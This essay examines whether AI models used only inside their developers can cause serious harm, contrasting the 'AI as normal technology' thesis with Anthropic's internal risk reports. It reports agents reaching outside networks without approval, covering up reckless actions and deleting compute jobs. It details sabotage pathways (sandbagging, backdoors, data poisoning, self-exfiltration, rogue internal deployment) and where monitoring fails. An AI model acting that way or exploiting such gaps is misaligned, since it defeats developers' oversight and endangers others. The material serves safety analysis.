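# Whether an AI system used only inside its developer can cause serious harm

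## The claim that AI does harm only when it is deployed

Companies that develop artificial intelligence also use it. A newly trained model can write code, start experiments on the company's computers and read the results while no customer has access to it. Internal use means the use of an AI model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether a model used only internally can do serious harm. Some hold that AI becomes dangerous when somebody deploys it with power in the world, and that a model still inside the laboratory has no such power. Others reply that a model working for an AI developer already has significant access to software, computers and the people who run them.

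The models at issue are agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a browser. What an agent can do depends partly on its skill and partly on its affordances, which are the actions its setting allows, such as changing code, using a password or starting a computing job. The same model has few affordances when it answers a stranger's questions in a chat window and many when it works inside a company's systems. The worry about internal use is mostly about misalignment, which means that a system acts on aims or habits that its developer did not intend and would reject. Misuse is a separate problem because it requires a person with bad intentions.

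In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the case for focusing on deployment in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions and over decades. They do not expect AI to stay weak. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized their thesis as a long causal chain between gains in AI capability and effects on society. The chain has several steps, and each could fail separately.

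### The argument, step by step

The claim starts from a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do if given the chance, and power, which is the ability to change the world. Power depends on access, resources and the consent of others as well as on capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses humans as an example. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools.

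Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the path to disaster in two steps, from rising capability to rising power and from rising power to a loss of human control. Those who fear superintelligence, they say, have given up on preventing the first step and try to ensure that a system with unlimited power would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they prefer to prevent the first step by having people withhold power from AI systems. This would fail if capability turned into power without anyone's consent. The clearest sign would be an agent that used its own skill to get access nobody had given it, and the sign would be more worrying if the people guarding that access had done their job well.

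The essay divides the passage from laboratory to society into invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (the decision of a person, team or firm to use them) and diffusion (the spread of that use). Each stage has its own maximum speed. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working around it. The essay states that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment and not from development. In the later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor omit the adverb and state that both "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The first version allows for an occasional accident inside a laboratory, but serious harm from a model that its developer was still training, testing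 or using for its own work would refute the second.

The evidence on slow diffusion applies less well to internal use. Diffusion is slow because it requires building products, changing workflows and satisfying regulators. A developer using its own model meets these obstacles in their mildest form, since it builds the tool, employs the first users and needs no sales contract. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), where they separate their argument about jobs, which rests on the speed of diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which rests on the balance between attack and defence. They were writing about human attackers, but the same seems to apply to an agent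 acting against its developer's wishes.

The third step concerns AI that improves AI. An old fear is that if each model helps to design, train or test its successor, the successors would quickly move beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be)" external to it, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. They are both describing these limits and recommending them. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one.

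AI in a hospital is subject to external limits, since regulators supervise medical devices and doctors are liable for malpractice. For an agent inside an AI developer, the most immediate limits are ones the developer has made, such as access controls, monitoring software and a colleague who has to approve changes. These are also outside the model, but many of them are software, and writing software may be the agent's job. The third step would fail if the agent, or a successor it had helped to build, weakened the limits around itself. It would also fail if the developer let the limits lapse because each new model seemed trustworthy enough to be given more freedom than the last.

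The last step, in the essay's section on catastrophic misalignment, is about trust. Narayanan and Kapoor take up the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. They reply that nobody would give such a system the means to do this. Long before it could make consequential decisions, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts", and a system without common sense would fail there. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard this as a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology, not a matter of luck.

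One difficulty is that a system could pass the small tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deceptive alignment and acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. A system could also spoil the tests by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which would hide how capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor classify deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deceit, and keep several layers of defence in case one fails.

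Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that early trials can miss a lot even when no deception is involved. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but was no help at the bedside. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to explain why AI spreads slowly where lives depend on it, but it also shows that organisations gave a system serious work because of a trial that measured the wrong thing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not foreseen.

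The passage also covers only access to consequential *decisions*, a gap that matters more for internal use. An agent that repairs a small fault in a program decides nothing of consequence, but it may need credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a computer system that a user may enter it. Those credentials may give it access to much more than the faulty program. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay elsewhere includes a remedy, the security principle of "least privilege", under which each user gets the minimum access that the task requires. Whether AI developers apply this principle to their own agents is a question of fact. If they grant broad access before an agent has any record to justify it, or if agents with a good record in small jobs go wrong in large ones, the fourth step does not hold.

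### Two senses of deployment

Much of the dispute is about what "deployment" means. It can mean release to outsiders, as it does in California's law on advanced AI. Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), to deploy a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count. But "deployment" can also mean any use in which a system has real permissions, whoever the user is.

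Narayanan and Kapoor use "deployment" in more than one sense. When they insist in the guide that deployment is not diffusion, they mean a company putting a new capability into a product such as a chatbot. Their definition of adoption is wider. It includes a decision by a team or a firm to use a technology, so it covers a developer's own engineers. In the essay, they also raise the case of an agent that "escapes" from "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" and makes copies of itself. Here the deployer is whoever was running the agent. Such an escape might involve self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers that its developer does not control. They say they will address this case under misalignment, but that part of the essay never returns to copying, which leaves only their general answers of staged trust and strong defences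 elsewhere.

If "deployed" means released, the claim is bold and easy to test, since it implies that an unreleased model does no serious harm. If it means put to use, the claim does not imply that internal use is safe, because internal use is deployment. An agent that can change its developer's code and start jobs on its developer's machines has real permissions in a real company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and in the second sense it nearly is, because a system that affects nothing cannot hurt anyone.

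An incident in July 2026 shows how the two senses of "deployed" differ. Agents being tested inside OpenAI reached the open internet and then the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's own computers the whole time. In the first sense, nobody had deployed these agents, yet they intruded on another company. In the second sense, OpenAI had deployed them, though with more access than it intended. The second sense therefore has to cover the access a system actually has, including any it has obtained for itself, which a developer's list of approved permissions may not show.

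The California statute avoids the problem by giving "deploy" its narrow meaning and regulating activity inside the developer as well. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

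Once internal use counts as deployment, the remaining claim is about control. If an AI system's power depends on its permissions, whoever grants them can limit the harm, whether in a laboratory or a bank. The developer can restrict access, monitor what agents do and design systems so that people can reverse an agent's actions. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor call "downstream" also remain useful, since a power grid with sound software is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

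The argument from the long causal chain is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor value the chain because it gives individuals, organisations and policymakers many points at which to intervene. Between a developer and its own agent, the chain is very short. For most of it, only the developer can intervene. Often only the developer knows there is anything to intervene in, and customers cannot complain about a product they have never seen.

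Two passages in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay come close to this worry. The first lists measures that Narayanan and Kapoor think risk giving AI more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources. One is "AI organizations", complex systems of many agents that work under the developer's control and in parallel with traditional organisations. The second passage is about delegation, which is giving an AI system work or decisions that people previously handled, with less checking of each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI finish larger tasks from end to end, but they also expect the dangers to act as a natural check, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth the money. That seems right for errors that the employer notices. But if a misaligned agent wrote code that ran well, its employer would see no such errors and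 would have a strong commercial reason to give it more to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view on controlling AI. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had slipped their developers' control in a number of cases, and the two responded in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). They still hold that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and they agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. But they now describe the control of agents as an unsolved problem, and say that control will keep pace with capability only if enough money and effort go into it. They ask for better research, usable tools, and changes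 in how AI companies are organised so that staff adopt the tools, and they want the companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still emphasise permissions and institutions, but they now apply that emphasis inside the developer, which is far from the view that a model still in the laboratory needs no attention yet.

### A yardstick for serious harm

None of this can be settled without some idea of how much harm is serious, and the California statute sets a threshold. In the text held by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly has the same figures. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level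 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A misaligned agent used internally might do the second or third.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a stricter definition of catastrophe in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar amount is at least a hundred times the Californian figure. The causal test was also stricter. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation had to be something that would not have happened without it, while the statute requires only a material contribution. The lower threshold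 is more useful for judging internal use, because few people would hesitate to call an event that met it serious, even if the event left the wider world much as it was.

The statute's definition still fits some cases badly. It counts intangible property, so the theft of a frontier model's weights could arguably pass the billion-dollar mark without any injury or physical damage. The requirement of "a single incident" is a poor fit for harm that builds up slowly, for example when one model introduces a flaw into its successor that shows up in many small ways. Developers must still report some events that fall short of the definition as "critical safety incidents". These include a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, where this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no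 one has been injured.

Based on what the companies had made public, the Hugging Face intrusion came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited. Such events can still be evidence about the larger danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further observation or research could settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the matter. By that standard, a small incident inside an AI company is evidence that could help settle the question. Learning from it requires tracing a pathway, a described sequence from an AI system's unwanted action to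 serious harm, and finding the step at which the real case stopped.

### The affordances in question

How far an AI agent can get toward causing serious harm depends on the access and resources it has, and an agent used inside an AI developer may have several kinds that a public chatbot lacks. It may be able to read and change code, including the code that trains, tests or monitors other models. It may hold credentials, some of which may work on systems outside the company. It may also have access to the processors used to train and run models, and could then start jobs that nobody asked for.

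An agent with authority over research, such as choosing experiments or judging their results, influences what the successor model will be like, and a small bias in its judgement could be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. A developer can also run many copies of one model at the same time, and if the model has a bad habit, all the copies probably have it. Finally, staff may trust an agent enough to accept its code after a glance or act on its advice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, but an agent that staff already trust seldom has to persuade them.

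A human insider, someone whose position gives them legitimate access that outsiders lack, could have every one of these affordances except the copies. Employers have long had to guard against the few insiders who abuse their access. The affordances are probably not equally dangerous. Altered code does nothing until somebody runs it, and a large computing budget is of little use against the outside world without some connection to it. An agent with credentials for another company's systems is much closer to doing damage on the Californian scale, even if it has no say in research and staff don't particularly trust it.

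## Anthropic's internal models and the access they hold

Anthropic's published assessments of its own models give part of the answer to what an agent can reach inside an AI developer. It assessed Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April. In August it assessed Claude Mythos 5 together with a model it calls Model 2. The general public could use both Opus models, but Mythos Preview went only to a small group of customers, and Model 2 has been used only inside the company. Anthropic has therefore had to assess some of its most capable models with little or no experience of how they behave when outsiders use them.

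Anthropic has an incentive to evaluate its own models leniently, but its reports are still useful because it admits much in them that weakens its case.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, on Opus 4.6, covers a narrow kind of harm. It defines sabotage as a model using its tools and access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The bar for "catastrophe" is much higher than the one in the California statute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers models that the company runs only internally, and its examples of catastrophe are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. So when Anthropic calls a risk "very low", that does not mean its models are very unlikely to do damage on the scale set by the statute.

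### What Mythos Preview was allowed to do

The April report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), describes in detail how staff used one internal model, Mythos Preview. They used it for research, model training, security work and the safeguards on released products. It wrote code and generated data, often as an autonomous agent and sometimes with little human interaction. It could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, but it was not completely reliable. Anthropic let it do more than earlier models and checked on it less often because it seemed more dependable.

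The model did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that decide who may enter which system. Withholding this permission was sensible because an agent that could change those settings could give itself almost any other permission. Anthropic also protected its models' weights by requiring a second employee to approve requests for access to them, and by limiting network traffic so that moving such large files out of the company would be slow. But Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access". It designed its weight security to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It did not claim it could stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. An agent with similar access would seem to count as a sophisticated insider.

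Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and that "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways". It also did not rely on the model lacking skill, because it thought the model might be able to do every task the pathways required if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again.

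Narayanan and Kapoor propose keeping AI safe by withholding power from it. Anthropic did withhold some power from the model, and these limits may well have made sabotage harder. But the model needed wide access to be useful, so most of the protection had to come from the model's good behaviour and from people or software monitoring it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect trust to be extended in stages, which also fits this case poorly. Anthropic wrote that when it began using Mythos Preview internally, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". When early versions met an obstacle, they sometimes took reckless measures to get past it, and in rare cases they seemed to cover up what they had done. Twice, the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour during real work inside the company rather than in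 the tests it had designed to find such behaviour.

Anthropic noticed the behaviour, changed the training, and saw no further incidents of the most severe kind in later versions. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect an employer to respond in roughly the same way to a robot that breaks traffic laws. But the trial took place in the company's own research and engineering, where most of the pathways to harm that Anthropic identifies begin.

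Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs. Because the model behaved better, staff gave it more to do with less supervision, which made its remaining failures more harmful.

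### The eight pathways

Each of Anthropic's pathways ends in a situation that would make a later disaster more likely, such as a corrupted experiment or an unmonitored copy of a model, rather than in the harm itself. The company concentrates on cases where the increase would be very large, such as a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It listed eight pathways for Opus 4.6. In four of them the harm comes through a successor model or the research meant to make it safe, in two the model escapes its developer's control, and in two the model does damage while working for another organisation.

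In **diffuse sandbagging**, a model that did much of a company's safety research would deliberately do it badly, with buggy code, invented data, slow experiments and unpromising ideas. Each act would take little skill, but it would be hard to underperform often enough to hold the research back without the model's safety work looking oddly worse than its other work. Anthropic thought that such sandbagging was unlikely to mislead staff completely about a project that at least one of them treated as a priority, or to more than quadruple the time needed to build an experiment or safeguard correctly. A delay within that limit could still be serious if models are improving quickly.

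In **targeted undermining**, the model would interfere with safety research only a few times, at well-chosen moments. It might plant a damaging bug, or tamper with an important experiment to reverse the result and mislead researchers. Anyone who saw such an act would probably recognise it as sabotage, but there would be few acts to notice. Anthropic expected to be able to undo most of the damage if it found out reasonably soon. It was less confident in its monitoring when a model suggested hypotheses or interpreted results, because a bad contribution in that work can look like an honest opinion.

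A model could leave backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, in the company's software for later models to exploit. To make much difference, the backdoors would have to be easy for a later model to find, hard for staff to find, and useful in ways that the code's existing flaws were not. Anthropic thought meeting these conditions would take strategic planning or many attempts. Its staff also reviewed security-related code more consistently than code for early-stage research.

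Mythos Preview helped to produce data, and some data of this kind is used to train other models. It could in theory poison such data so that a successor pursued a particular aim in particular circumstances. It would have to alter enough examples to affect the successor without making any single example, or the dataset as a whole, look suspicious. Anthropic excluded the ordinary case in which a successor picks up bad habits from an earlier model's output, because nobody, including the earlier model, would have intended it. A later section covers experiments on corrupted research and data, which give some idea of how difficult deliberate poisoning would be.

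A model could begin any of these four with access to code, data or research, and without customers or an internet connection. All four require somebody to build a later model, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody is harmed until somebody uses that model. Their claim would then hold as worded, but it would be much less reassuring, because the harmful act would have happened during internal use and the earlier model might have spoiled the research that should reveal the act's effects before release.

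**Self-exfiltration.** To escape, a model would need access to its weights, a way to send them out of the company, and enough bought or stolen computing power to keep running elsewhere. Anthropic thought sustaining such an operation was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's ability. It also considered the stakes lower than for most other pathways, and argued that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

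In a rogue internal deployment, the model could start a copy of itself on the developer's own machines with weaker safeguards, and the copy could then work unmonitored for a long time. Of the six pathways in the April report, this one seems closest to what Mythos Preview had already done. Anthropic thought it at least somewhat plausible that the model would start such a copy for an innocent purpose, such as getting around a permission or a usage limit. Anthropic had no evidence that the copy would then do anything harmful, but warned that even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

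**Sabotage at other AI developers and in governments.** The remaining two pathways depend on outside customers. Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies, including some other developers of advanced AI, to use Opus 4.6. A model could undermine research at another well-resourced AI company or distort decisions inside a government, and Anthropic would know much less about what the model was doing there than about what it was doing inside Anthropic.

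In April, Anthropic dropped both of these pathways because Mythos Preview had no general release. Restricting access therefore removed two of the eight pathways. This was a gain, since governments make decisions that an AI developer cannot, but the other six remained. Of those six, only self-exfiltration takes a model outside its developer's systems.

For each remaining pathway, Anthropic graded its reasons for thinking that major harm was unlikely.

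| Pathway | The model is unlikely to try | Monitoring | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Moderate | Weak | Staff check its work: moderate. Training rewards good work on similar tasks: weak |
| Targeted undermining | Moderate | Moderate | Staff check its work: weak |
| Code backdoors | Moderate | Moderate | Other security measures: moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Weak | Better checks in future: weak |
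| Self-exfiltration | Moderate | Weak | Limited stakes: moderate. Security around the weights: weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Weak for starting a copy, moderate for using it harmfully | Weak | Staff would notice missing computing power: weak |

None of the grades is higher than moderate, so the overall rating depends on several imperfect reasons that support the same conclusion. This is a reasonable way to argue if the reasons are independent, but these are only partly independent, because a model that was good at hiding its intentions would weaken both the case that it has no harmful aims and the case that monitoring would catch it. Anthropic also claimed only that the pathways it listed, and others with similar remedies, covered the vast majority of the relevant risk.

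### Attempt and success

A model can do harm through a pathway only if it attempts the harmful action and succeeds. Anthropic based its ratings on separate estimates of how likely each was, and gave no numbers for either. It had used similar reasoning for Opus 4, when it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection (Anthropic, 2025).

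To judge how likely an attempt is, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues one unwanted aim across most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. A coherently misaligned model is more dangerous because it can wait for the best opportunity or combine many small actions. It should also be easier to detect, since almost any situation might expose it. Anthropic looked for both kinds in Mythos Preview by monitoring its training, putting it in staged situations and reviewing its work inside the company, and found no sign of a coherent misaligned aim.

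Such signs might be absent because the model had no harmful inclinations, because it hid them, or because nobody put it in a situation that would bring them out. Anthropic discounted concealment because Mythos Preview did badly in tests of keeping secrets. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an assigned task while secretly carrying out another. Earlier models had almost never escaped detection when they wrote out long chains of reasoning, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. When told to act only if it was confident of success, it attempted just one task and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts at it.

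These rates are low, but Anthropic points out weaknesses in the tests. The tests put the secret in the model's instructions, and such a secret may be harder to hide than an aim the model acquired in training. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model deliberately underperformed. In about 8% of the training episodes in one phase, a technical error gave the software that scored the model access to its written reasoning. Anthropic did not know whether this had taught the model to leave things out of that reasoning.

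The rating rests largely on nobody having seen a harmful attempt, which is a better argument than it sounds. Failing to see something is good evidence that it isn't there if one has looked in the right places and it would have been hard to miss. Anthropic looked at a great deal of real work, where the model had real opportunities to cause harm, and it did find reckless behaviour and dishonesty. But a competent, patient saboteur might have been harder to spot than a model clumsily trying to finish its task.

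Anthropic tested its audits by training models to misbehave and checking whether its auditors could find them. The auditors succeeded in three exercises and failed in the fourth and most recent. The model in that exercise introduced flaws into code only after a user had worked with it across several sessions that shared a memory file, and the audit did not reproduce those conditions. The failure shows that a harmful model can pass an audit. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour, which supports the company's case for having more than one defence.

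Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring to detect attempts. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, read records of much of the internal agents' work, and software passed the most suspicious cases to researchers, who examined about 50 a week. When the company planted five records of simulated misbehaviour among a day's traffic, the system passed four to researchers. It also flagged both incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted computing jobs, but a filter later in the process kept them from reaching a person, probably because that filter prioritised the pathways described above.

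A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The detection rate was about zero against the best strategy that a human devised. Anthropic answered that Mythos Preview did not know about the weaknesses and was unlikely to exploit them without being able to practise. It acknowledged that this was, to a significant extent, "security by obscurity". Such secrecy is hard to maintain against a model that works on the company's own security, although Anthropic thought the necessary information rarely reached its agents.

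The system reads records after the event, so it is a reasonable defence against a corrupted experiment, which staff can repeat, but a poor one against the loss of the weights, which nobody can reverse. Anthropic also argued that a model willing to attack once would probably attack more than once and so give itself away. That argument depends on how many copies are running, a point for the later discussion of scale. The system did not cover the trial-and-error part of training or most evaluations. Anthropic used other checks in training and kept records of most evaluations, but an agent could act for some time before anybody read those records.

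### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk rating hardly changed until August. Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It also judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, "but higher than for previous models". In the June system card (a developer's technical report on a new model) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the risk remained very low, and added that the general release of Fable 5 had opened new pathways to harm. The wording "very low" comes from a July copy of the system card. A June copy has "low", which was probably a mistake, since Anthropic was describing the risk as unchanged and had previously rated it very low.

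Anthropic's February and April ratings cover slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible source of harm. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but kept harm that arose as a side effect of misaligned behaviour. If an agent destroyed something important through incompetence alone, the damage would therefore count only under the February rating.

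On August 14, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, including several in its own products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests. These breaches matter for the estimate because they happened in evaluations, and in April Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal agents did not cover most evaluations.

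The rating changed mostly because Anthropic became less confident. In the system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the period covered by the August report ended on July 15. Anthropic disclosed its own three breaches on July 30, so it changed its view of models it was already using after learning something new. This is to its credit, but it also suggests that the earlier "very low" rating reflected a gap in what Anthropic knew.

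Zvi Mowshowitz examines the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). By his account, Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic accepts that many of its later claims would fail if this one were false. If models cannot hide well, the absence of signs is evidence against serious misalignment, and staff would probably catch any misalignment before it caused a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that the argument supports a rating of "very low" for the pathways it covers, but chooses "low" out of caution.

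Mowshowitz agrees that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice as much as it thinks. He points out that the company learned of the breaches in its own tests only through a review it carried out after events at OpenAI. This objection is fair but limited. The models in those tests were not hiding from Anthropic, as far as anyone has shown, and the company had not been looking there. Better coverage would fix that gap, but it would do less about a model that did try to hide.

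Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's April argument about escape. Anthropic found it reassuring that the stakes of self-exfiltration were limited, partly because Mythos Preview would have difficulty supporting itself outside the company. Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything but "quite bad". His view is more persuasive for a stronger model, which should have less difficulty supporting itself.

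### When the public never uses a model

Model 2 is the clearest case so far of a model that a leading developer values and keeps for itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a measure of how well models could replace Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz estimates that its lead on a broader index of capability was only about a month of progress. He speculates that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, or may have held it back because it was too dangerous or would help competitors. The August report also mentions a Model 1, which resembles the Mythos models and which Anthropic does not expect to use widely even inside the company.

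The August report restores the two pathways that involve other organisations because it also covers Mythos 5. As long as Model 2 stays inside Anthropic, those two should not apply to it, but the other six should. Model 2 is particularly strong in the kind of research that several of those six depend on.

Keeping a model private also removes the evidence that public use provides about it. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and said that weeks of public use without a major incident had increased its confidence. Anthropic had made a similar argument in February. It reasoned that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for fairly important work, that a coherent harmful aim would probably have come to light, and that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be very different because it closely resembled its predecessor.

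Public use provides much more evidence about a model's general character than about diffuse sandbagging or poisoned data. Millions of people will put a model into situations that no tester imagined, and Anthropic noted that it often hears about odd behaviour through user feedback, emails and social media. But very few of those people ask the model to write the software that monitors other models, or to run safety experiments at an AI company. A model with an aim that appeared only in such work could be in public use for months without incident.

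When a model stays private, Anthropic can learn from its own staff's experience of using it. This has an advantage over any test, since a model doing real work cannot be behaving well merely because it has recognised a test. Staff use also covers the tasks that matter most to the internal pathways. Anthropic acknowledges that such use may be less varied and less hostile than other testing, and so may never produce the strange situation in which a model goes wrong. Anthropic must also give the model access to the systems it is trying to protect, so it exposes them while it is still finding out how the model behaves.

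Experience with similar released models can fill part of the gap. Model 2 is not far ahead of Mythos 5, and the public has used Fable 5, which was released alongside Mythos 5. But the comparison becomes weaker with each model a company keeps private. Anthropic had already given it less weight for Mythos Preview, because the step up from Opus 4.6 was larger than the steps between earlier releases. If a developer used one private model to build another, and then a third, the newest model the public had used would soon be several generations old.

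Outside reviewers could supply some of what is missing if the company shows them enough. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another part of the February report, that it received five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is far more than the public gets, but it is still mainly Anthropic's own account. A METR employee provided a stronger check by spending three weeks attacking the monitoring system, which tested a claim that Anthropic would otherwise have made about itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but did not do so.

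Even basic facts about access are hard to establish from outside the company. After the July disclosures, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic, and a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office lists questions they still wanted fully answered, including which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach.

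## How fast AI developers hand over their own work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system consequential work only after it has proved itself on lesser jobs. This expectation is about pace as well as order, since they think proof takes time and so the handover will be slow. In their guide, they say they expect the effects of AI to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. AI developers are a good test of this view, because they know better than most users how their models fail and have more to gain from using them anyway. If this view holds for developers too, a better model would not lead them to hand over much of their own work within a year or two.

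How much harm a developer's models could do depends partly on how much work it delegates to them. In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that sabotage on the scale that worried it would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing and reworking their output. It considered such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely ran significant technical workflows with very little human oversight, as senior engineers do, though this would depend on the models' aims and on how well the company monitored them.

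### Shares of code and research

AI developers have published several figures for how much of their work AI now does. The US Census Bureau asks American firms whether they use AI.

| Measure | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | Lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
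| Google, new code | Code that AI generates and engineers accept | Over 25%, October 2024 | 50%, and after that 75% |
| Anthropic, AI research and development | Work in which Claude can do most of a task while a person supervises | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| US firms | Firms that report using AI | About 18%, November 2025 | About 22%, July 2026 |

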